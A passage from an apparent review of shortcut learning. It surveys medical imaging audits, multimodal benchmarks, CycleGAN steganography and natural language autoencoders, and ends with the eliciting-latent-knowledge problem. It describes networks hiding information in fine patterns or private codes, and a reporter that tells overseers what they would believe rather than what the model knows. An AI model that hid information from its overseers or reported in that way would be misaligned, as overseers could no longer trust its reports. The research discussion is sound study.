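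A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, so some of the performance that remained in Spain may have come from their position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but it assumes that the half of their performance that the networks lost came entirely from shortcuts.

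Chest drains are a clearer example of a cue that works across hospitals. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. A network that looks for drains could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public collections when images with drains were left out.

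### A copyright tag and a tank

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit of a classifier trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and heat maps for those pictures highlighted the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

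Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised those some other way, and an auditor who checked only a few examples could easily have missed the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heat maps automatically so that an unusual pattern would stand out. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later audited a network trained on the same collection and found that the network relied on the tag in one picture and on the rider in another.

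The most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and finds no primary source. The versions differ on whether the network separated tanks from forest or American tanks from Russian ones, and on whether the giveaway was the weather, the time of day or the film processing. The essay traces the story to a 1960s conference, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked whether a network might be detecting brightness.

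A similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the images has a real source, but people often retell it wrongly. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

### Language models that need only half the problem

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this.

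Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses, without the premises. It was right on about 67% of the problems in SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53% of those in MultiNLI. Guessing would get about a third right in either dataset. The classifier could use clues in how people had written the hypotheses. They often used a negative word such as "nobody" when asked for a sentence that contradicted the premise, and often added a detail, such as a purpose, when asked for one that might or might not be true given the premise.

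Strictly speaking, this is an audit of the dataset, because it shows that a shortcut was available but not that models given both sentences used it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on both sentences, which did much worse on the problems that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. This suggests that the models used the shortcut, but it isn't conclusive, because some of those problems may simply be harder.

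McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the models more directly by writing conflict cases. They suspected that models answered "follows" whenever the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. That rule works for many ordinary problems but fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Their test set, HANS, contains thousands of sentence pairs built around this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong one in the other half.

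The tested models had all done well on MultiNLI. BERT, then one of the best language models, got about 84% of its problems right. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the suspected rule gave the correct answer, but they did far worse than guessing on most of the pairs where it gave the wrong one. Random errors would have put them near 50%, so scores this low mean the models were following something very close to that rule.

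### Medical questions answered without the image

Recent audits apply the same idea to models that take both images and text. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a typical set-up where a model answers each multiple-choice question four times: with the full input, without the image, without the question, and with only the answer options.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports model accuracy on 7,706 medical questions when parts of the input are withheld. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answered 31.4% correctly when given only the answer options, 56.6% when also given the question, and 68.0% when given the image as well. A smaller model that never received the image scored 53.75%, which was higher than the scores of four of the eight multimodal models listed with it.

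*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks, removing the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and they often described the missing images in detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Audits that tell the model the image is missing, as the prompts in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* do, may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without one.

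Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the hypothesis-only classifier, this result shows that the benchmark contains a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the leading models used it.

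The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On a five-option benchmark, for example, a model that scored 65% with images and 45% without them would keep 69% of its accuracy, but only 56% of its accuracy above chance.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy with a related weakness. They delete every question that any of three models answers correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of the questions on each of three benchmarks. But this method would delete about half of the questions even if all three models picked at random among five options. On one cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance, probably because the deletions left many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

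Tests that remove an input are harder to interpret when a model refuses to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models without images on 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want it to do.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoid this problem by replacing the X-ray instead of removing it. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lung. For the questions about findings, they then substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect reader would change no answers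 in the first case and all of them in the second.

| System | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed, same finding | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

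LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so it was reacting to the image but not to the finding. The other three multimodal models did use the finding, but when a new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they repeated their old answer in about half of the cases they had originally answered correctly.

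The text-only model outperformed two of the models that were given the X-ray. On one group of 452 questions, where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three multimodal models that used the image. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On the questions that needed the image, all three did better than the text-only model. In a separate test on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

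### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Foundation models for pathology turn pictures of these slices into lists of numbers, which developers use to build diagnostic tools. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so each picture also contains features specific to its hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others to which the model gave the most similar numbers, and calculated

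robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

A value below 1 means that the model groups images more by centre than by cancer type. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. Virchow2 scored 1.2. A simple classifier using the numbers Phikon-v2 produces for each image identified the cancer type 83% of the time and the centre 99.3%.

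A model's features may encode which hospital an image came from without affecting any diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined misclassified images. They used a classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours, and checked which hospital the neighbours behind each wrong label came from. If the hospital had no effect, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

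Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the audit to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant sample as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that models trained on more data tended to be more robust in this audit (correlation 0.69). Corrections applied after training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

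*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, another recent audit, reports more favourable results. It tested seven models on soft tissue tumours while varying the stain and the scanner. Several performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. The two results are compatible because a diagnostic tool can learn to ignore which hospital a slide came from, even if the underlying model encodes it. The last layers that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained learned to ignore backgrounds in a similar way.

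### Models trained without labels

Many foundation models learn from images without diagnosis or category labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined whether shortcuts also arise in this kind of training. One of their cases was PubMedCLIP, a medical model trained to match images to text. They used it to build a COVID-19 detector from 2,597 NIH images, all negative, and 535 images, some positive and some negative, from the online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used.

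The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the online collection. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of positive images, the similarity came from the writing on the X-rays. The flaw was therefore already in the foundation model and could affect any other detector built on it.

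The training method also mattered. CLIP, a general model trained to match images to text, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Two models trained by comparing different crops of the same picture relied on the truck itself. When the researchers pasted the logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the classifier relied only modestly on the logo.

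The effect was larger for a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which flags a product if its photograph differs too much from photographs of flawless ones. Part of the difference it measured came from fine-grained background noise. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, the noise disappeared, and the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

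### How common shortcuts are

None of these audits can establish what share of trained models rely on shortcuts. Researchers tend to audit models and datasets that already look suspicious, and an audit that finds nothing wrong is harder to publish. A clean result also covers only the cues the auditors thought to test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes closer to a survey. It checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. This result is encouraging for careful curation, but four collections are too few to estimate how common such differences are. Sharpness and contrast are also a different kind of cue from the hospital markers that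 misled DeGrave's networks.

It also helps when auditors report every system they examined. Lotfinia and colleagues did this, and they set their rule for sorting the systems before they ran the most important swap. Three of their five multimodal models used the X-ray to some extent. But they chose those five themselves, so the proportion is weak evidence about medical models in general.

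## Case reports: objectives without human labels that were met trivially

Labels are expensive, so researchers often use training signals that a program can compute from the data alone. For example, a program can cut pieces out of a photograph and score a network on working out where they belong. The answers come from the photograph itself, so they are always correct. But the designers usually don't need the answers. They want the network to learn something about the world to find them, and the score doesn't measure whether it did.

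### Colour fringes in patch prediction

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects from 1.3 million unlabelled photographs. Their program cut a square patch from a photograph and a second from one of the eight positions around it. The network had to predict which position the second patch came from. A cat's ears are above its mouth, so the researchers expected doing well at this task to require recognising objects and their parts.

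The researchers anticipated some shortcuts. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next reveals the answer, so they left a gap of half a patch between patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels. They also rejected a simpler task, spotting a patch pasted in from another photograph, because differences in colour and lighting would be enough to solve it.

The overlooked shortcut came from camera lenses. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the rest. The mismatch leaves thin green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the centre of the photograph. A network that detects these fringes can estimate where each patch was in the photograph, and therefore their relative position, without recognising what either patch shows.

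Doersch and colleagues noticed this when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar and found that some matches shared only their position in the photograph. As a check, they trained another network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting those images makes the network look more accurate than it was overall, but its error on them rose to 0.321 when the green-magenta differences were removed, so it was using colour to locate at least some of the patches. The test shows that a network can learn this cue, but it doesn't measure how much the original network relied on it.

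They tried two fixes, removing the green-magenta differences or replacing two of the three colour channels with noise. With either fix, an object detector that started from the trained network scored about 46% on a standard measure, compared with 40% for the same design trained from scratch. The network had therefore learned something about objects from the repaired task. Both fixes discard colour information that might have been useful. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring the colours while keeping the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes and preserves some of the colour.

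### Hidden details in image translation

CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style to another without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two more networks check whether the results look like real maps and photographs.

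Those judgements alone would not stop F from drawing a realistic map of somewhere else. Training therefore also lowers a "cycle" loss, which compares each image with its reconstruction:

loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. G can rebuild the photograph only if the map contains information about it. That information was supposed to be in the streets and buildings on the map.

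The rebuilt photographs were more accurate than the maps seemed to allow. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey there, but G reproduced the dots precisely. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

Further tests confirmed that the pattern carried the details. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly as much damage to the reconstruction as stronger noise. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise did little damage, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map. In another test, the researchers made two separate edits to the photograph, each adding a tree to a different part of a field, and recorded how each edit changed the map.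 When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

The objective required recovering the original photograph from the map, but many different photographs correspond to the same ordinary map, because it leaves out things like the colour of roofs and the position of trees. A translation without a hidden pattern would therefore always have a higher cycle loss than one with a hidden pattern, whereas in the cow and camel collection the intended rule scored almost as well as the shortcut. A low cycle loss is poor evidence that the streets on the map are in the right places, though they may be.

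The two networks also adapted to each other. As training continued, smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that the networks are less likely to learn to hide them in the picture.

### Feature suppression in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a point on a sphere. Training uses two altered versions of each image, made for instance by cropping it, and moves their points closer together while moving the points for different images apart. Designers want the points to reflect many features of the image because the points are then used as inputs for other tasks.

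A common loss for this, called InfoNCE, is

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two versions of an image, each s⁻ is its similarity to a different image, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature gives more weight to the most similar images.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding a feature completely, which they call suppressing it. Suppose images vary independently in colour and shape, and each feature is varied enough to spread the images evenly over the sphere. An encoder that uses only colour can put both versions of an image at the same point and spread different images evenly. With a very large number of comparison images, the loss rewards only these two properties. An encoder that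 uses only shape does equally well. Real features are rarely this varied, but the result means that suppression isn't necessarily a sign of unfinished training.

In their experiments, a lower loss sometimes went with a worse result. They trained 33 encoders, with different settings, on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, then tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from an encoder's output. Encoders with a lower loss did better on colour and worse on shape and texture. In a second dataset, with handwritten digits pasted over photographs, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects behind them. That comparison used only seven encoders, so it is weaker evidence.

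One possible remedy is to compare each image with others that are harder to tell apart from it. Robinson and colleagues found that this made the encoder represent shape and texture better but colour worse. They proved that this can happen because, if all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour does not help to separate them and every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it.

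The paper's method adds a second loss that lowers s⁺ and raises each s⁻ by a fixed amount, which makes the features already in use less sufficient. This improved all three features at once. On ordinary photographs, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1% on a set of 100 ImageNet categories.

### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Some tools for studying networks also need training, and their objectives can go wrong in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to turn a language model's activations into English. An activation is the long list of numbers that one layer of the model produces at one word, or part of a word, in the text it reads. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor,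 turns the description back into an activation. The training signal is how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.

This resembles CycleGAN, with an English description in place of the map. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

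The researchers then checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the exact wording carried little information. But many specific claims were false. A description might correctly identify the subject as a historical dynasty but name a king whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though reconstruction improved.

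Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, explains how false claims can survive. He replaced individual claims with false ones and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. For a publicly released verbalizer, he detected an effect for only about 2% of specific claims. The true share is probably higher because the test misses some claims that matter, but the reconstruction score depended mostly on the general subject.

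Dingeto did find private codes in a small artificial setting where he knew the content of every activation. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer wrote false statements that its reconstructor had learned to use as signals. He exposed them by substituting a separately trained reconstructor. Between 53% and 89% of the false statements affected the original reconstruction, but only 8% to 23% affected the new one, while true statements still mattered. Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, because an accurate paraphrase keeps the false claim. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed their reconstructions more than deleting false ones, so their descriptions were not simply arbitrary codes.

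*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting descriptions matter. One pair of models was first trained on Claude's honest guesses about what a model was representing, and another pair on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Both pairs were then trained in the same way to reconstruct activations. In the table, a reconstruction score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.

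| Starting descriptions | Score before reconstruction training | Score after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair nearly caught up with the first on reconstruction, although almost all of its claims remained false. A few true details may have been enough to reach that score, because even the false descriptions usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The experiment used a fairly small model and little data. Anthropic's tool for a much larger model made far more accurate claims, although its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

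Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is correct. The same distinction applies to the dots hidden in the map and the encoder that separates images by colour. A good reconstruction or agreement score shows that information was passed on, but not that it took the form the designers wanted. A related problem affects attempts to find a model's beliefs by training for consistent answers.

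More training can make the descriptions less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested how well descriptions revealed various facts, averaging over 12 training runs. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique a model might have used on a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that contribute more to reconstruction may replace these. Repeating the original text word for word would also satisfy the objective, but an auditor would learn nothing new from it.

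Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that another model judged true and penalising those it judged false. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which are harder to mark as false.

### Inflated effects of learned interventions

Another way to study a language model is to change an activation and see how the answer changes. Suppose a model reads a positive film review and has to complete "This movie is". In a method called activation patching, a researcher also runs the model on a negative review, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the answer moves from "great" towards "terrible". If copying one part of the activation moves the answer a long way, researchers often take that as evidence that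 the part represents the review's sentiment.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to copy. In its simplest form, it finds one direction and copies only the activation's component along it. The training loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer, here "terrible". The aim is to find where the network represents sentiment, but the loss rewards making the desired answer more probable.

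*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a puzzle in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. This seems impossible if the score measures what the network itself does, because copying the whole activation also copies the part that DAS copies.

In one example, an activation consists of two numbers, and the answer depends on their sum. Switching to the other review raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The direction that best moves the answer lies between the direction in which the activation changes and the one the answer responds to.

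| What the researcher copies | Change in the two numbers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The component along the best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The learned part raises the second number, which the review did not affect. The remaining part would cancel that increase, but DAS leaves it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction.

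Copying the whole activation is a good comparison because it involves no training. At the last activation before the output, it has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the entire input. The effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same starting directions to minimise the squared difference between its effect and T. Its effect now differed from T by a median of only 3.0%, which is strong evidence that the excess came mostly from the objective. The usual loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards effects larger than any the network produces by itself.

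The same happened inside the network, where copying the whole activation at one place usually has a smaller effect than T. In one model reading a film review, copying the whole activation at a verb moved the answer by 0.09 T, while using the DAS direction there moved it by 0.86 T. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation copying at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested, with a median difference of 0.14 T. At 4,300 places, DAS moved the answer even though whole-activation copying had no significant positive effect, though most of these DAS effects were small. When trained to match T, DAS exceeded the effect of whole-activation copying at most places, because the network produces only part of T at each one. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-activation copying at the same place removed most of the excess.

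The earlier *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described a related illusion in which patching works through a normally dormant pathway. Other researchers replied that such effects could still reveal real structure in a network. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle that dispute. A learned direction does move the answer further, so it shows what an intervention can make the network do. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting this effect alongside that of copying the whole activation, which shows what the network does with the information it already has there.

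This comparison can also show when an excess has been given too much weight. A published direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, where copying the whole activation gives exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it three times, it averaged 114.7%, but the uncertainty ranged from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not have outscored the whole activation. Benchmarks that count only how often the answer changes can miss a real excess, because a shift of T and a shift of 3T may both count as one success.

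## Thought experiment and tests: training a model to report what it knows

Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a cow, but a model may also make accurate predictions from evidence that people cannot follow. Its users would then want to ask it what is going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to argue that training a model to answer such questions may teach it to say what a person would believe instead of what it knows.

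### The guarded diamond

An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. The owners watch the room through a camera, but they don't understand most of the machinery. One trained model, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

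Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, and in this sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they have in mind cases where the predictor predicts the footage correctly because part of its computation tracks the tampering.

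The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two mechanisms would give the correct answer in all of these cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

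| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | in the room | in the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | gone | in the room |

The last row is a conflict case, but the designers cannot label it as they could a cow on sand, because the tampering fools them too. More labels of the other two kinds do not change how strongly the data favours one mechanism over the other, as in the calculation in bits for photographs without conflict cases. If people mislabel some convincing fakes, the human simulator matches those labels and the direct translator does not, so the mistakes favour the simulator.

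Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible score simulates the evaluator. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest answer loses points wherever the evaluator is wrong. They also prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent among the highest-scoring models may produce a simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods are not indifferent, since they favour whatever is easier to learn.

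The human simulator could be easier to learn than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people each make inferences using a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator needs a rule for converting the predictor's variables into the human ones, and this rule may get longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like human thought, while a simulation of human judgement stays the same size. For a small predictor, the direct translator could be easier to learn, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

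### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by having one person propose a training method and another look for a conceivable case where it fails. They reject a method after a single plausible failure because they want one that works however capable the model becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would.

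One proposal creates conflict cases by having a person tamper with the vault and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might learn some facts far more easily than anyone could explain them.

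The designers could also penalise reporters for using more computation. This could favour a direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over a human simulator, which has to reason from the footage as a person would. The penalty fails if simulating human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation and the predictor is so large that translation takes a lot. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the others, because a well-chosen set of training cases might make simulation require enough computation for the penalty to work.

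The designers could also penalise reporters that rely on late parts of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the footage last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage.

The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft itself is still uncertain. A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, which would make it faster than a direct translator but wrong.

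A proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter that gave the wrong answer in both worlds would earn the same reward.

The researchers still thought the problem might be solvable. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

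### The case for honest answers by default

Some researchers expect that training on easy questions will be enough. The predictor already has to represent what happens to the diamond, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to read the answer from that representation. On this view, the labels only have to show the model which of the things it already represents people are asking about, and a modest number of easy cases might do that.

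If this view is right, a model trained on easy questions should stay accurate on hard ones, including those its teachers would get wrong. More capable models should copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and researchers should still be able to read what a model has learned about the facts even when its output is false. Researchers have tested some of these predictions using questions whose answers they knew but withheld from training.

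### Searching for consistent answers

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside a language model using only logic. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's activations, gave each text a probability of being true. Training lowered the loss

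(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

where p is the probability for the "Yes" text and q the probability for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one to see if the models would imitate them. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would hope for this result from a probe that finds what a model knows, but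 it comes from a single model.

However, the loss is the same if p and q are swapped. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, whichever answer is correct. This holds for each question separately, so a probe that answered "yes" to every question with an even number of letters could reach a loss of zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the same is true of any yes-no property of the questions. They point out that the theorem shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may not find the others.

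Their experiments show that training does find some of them. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes trained for consistency separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

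A more realistic version added a sentence in which someone called Alice gave a random opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a small-scale human simulator, though Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt.

Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The prompt's examples show her answering correctly except when the subject is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the consistency probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and did well on other subjects. Two simpler methods without the consistency loss mostly gave the right answer for both companies and other subjects.

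Adding more logical checks might rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would rule out Alice. Representing what various people believe helps a language model predict their writing, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Models trained to err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used labels only where people could trust them. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts an addition result whose first digit is one too high. They did this with eight base models and 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

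The researchers then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Alice's labels match both the correct answer and what the model is about to say, so the researchers needed Bob's questions to determine which of the two a probe had learned.

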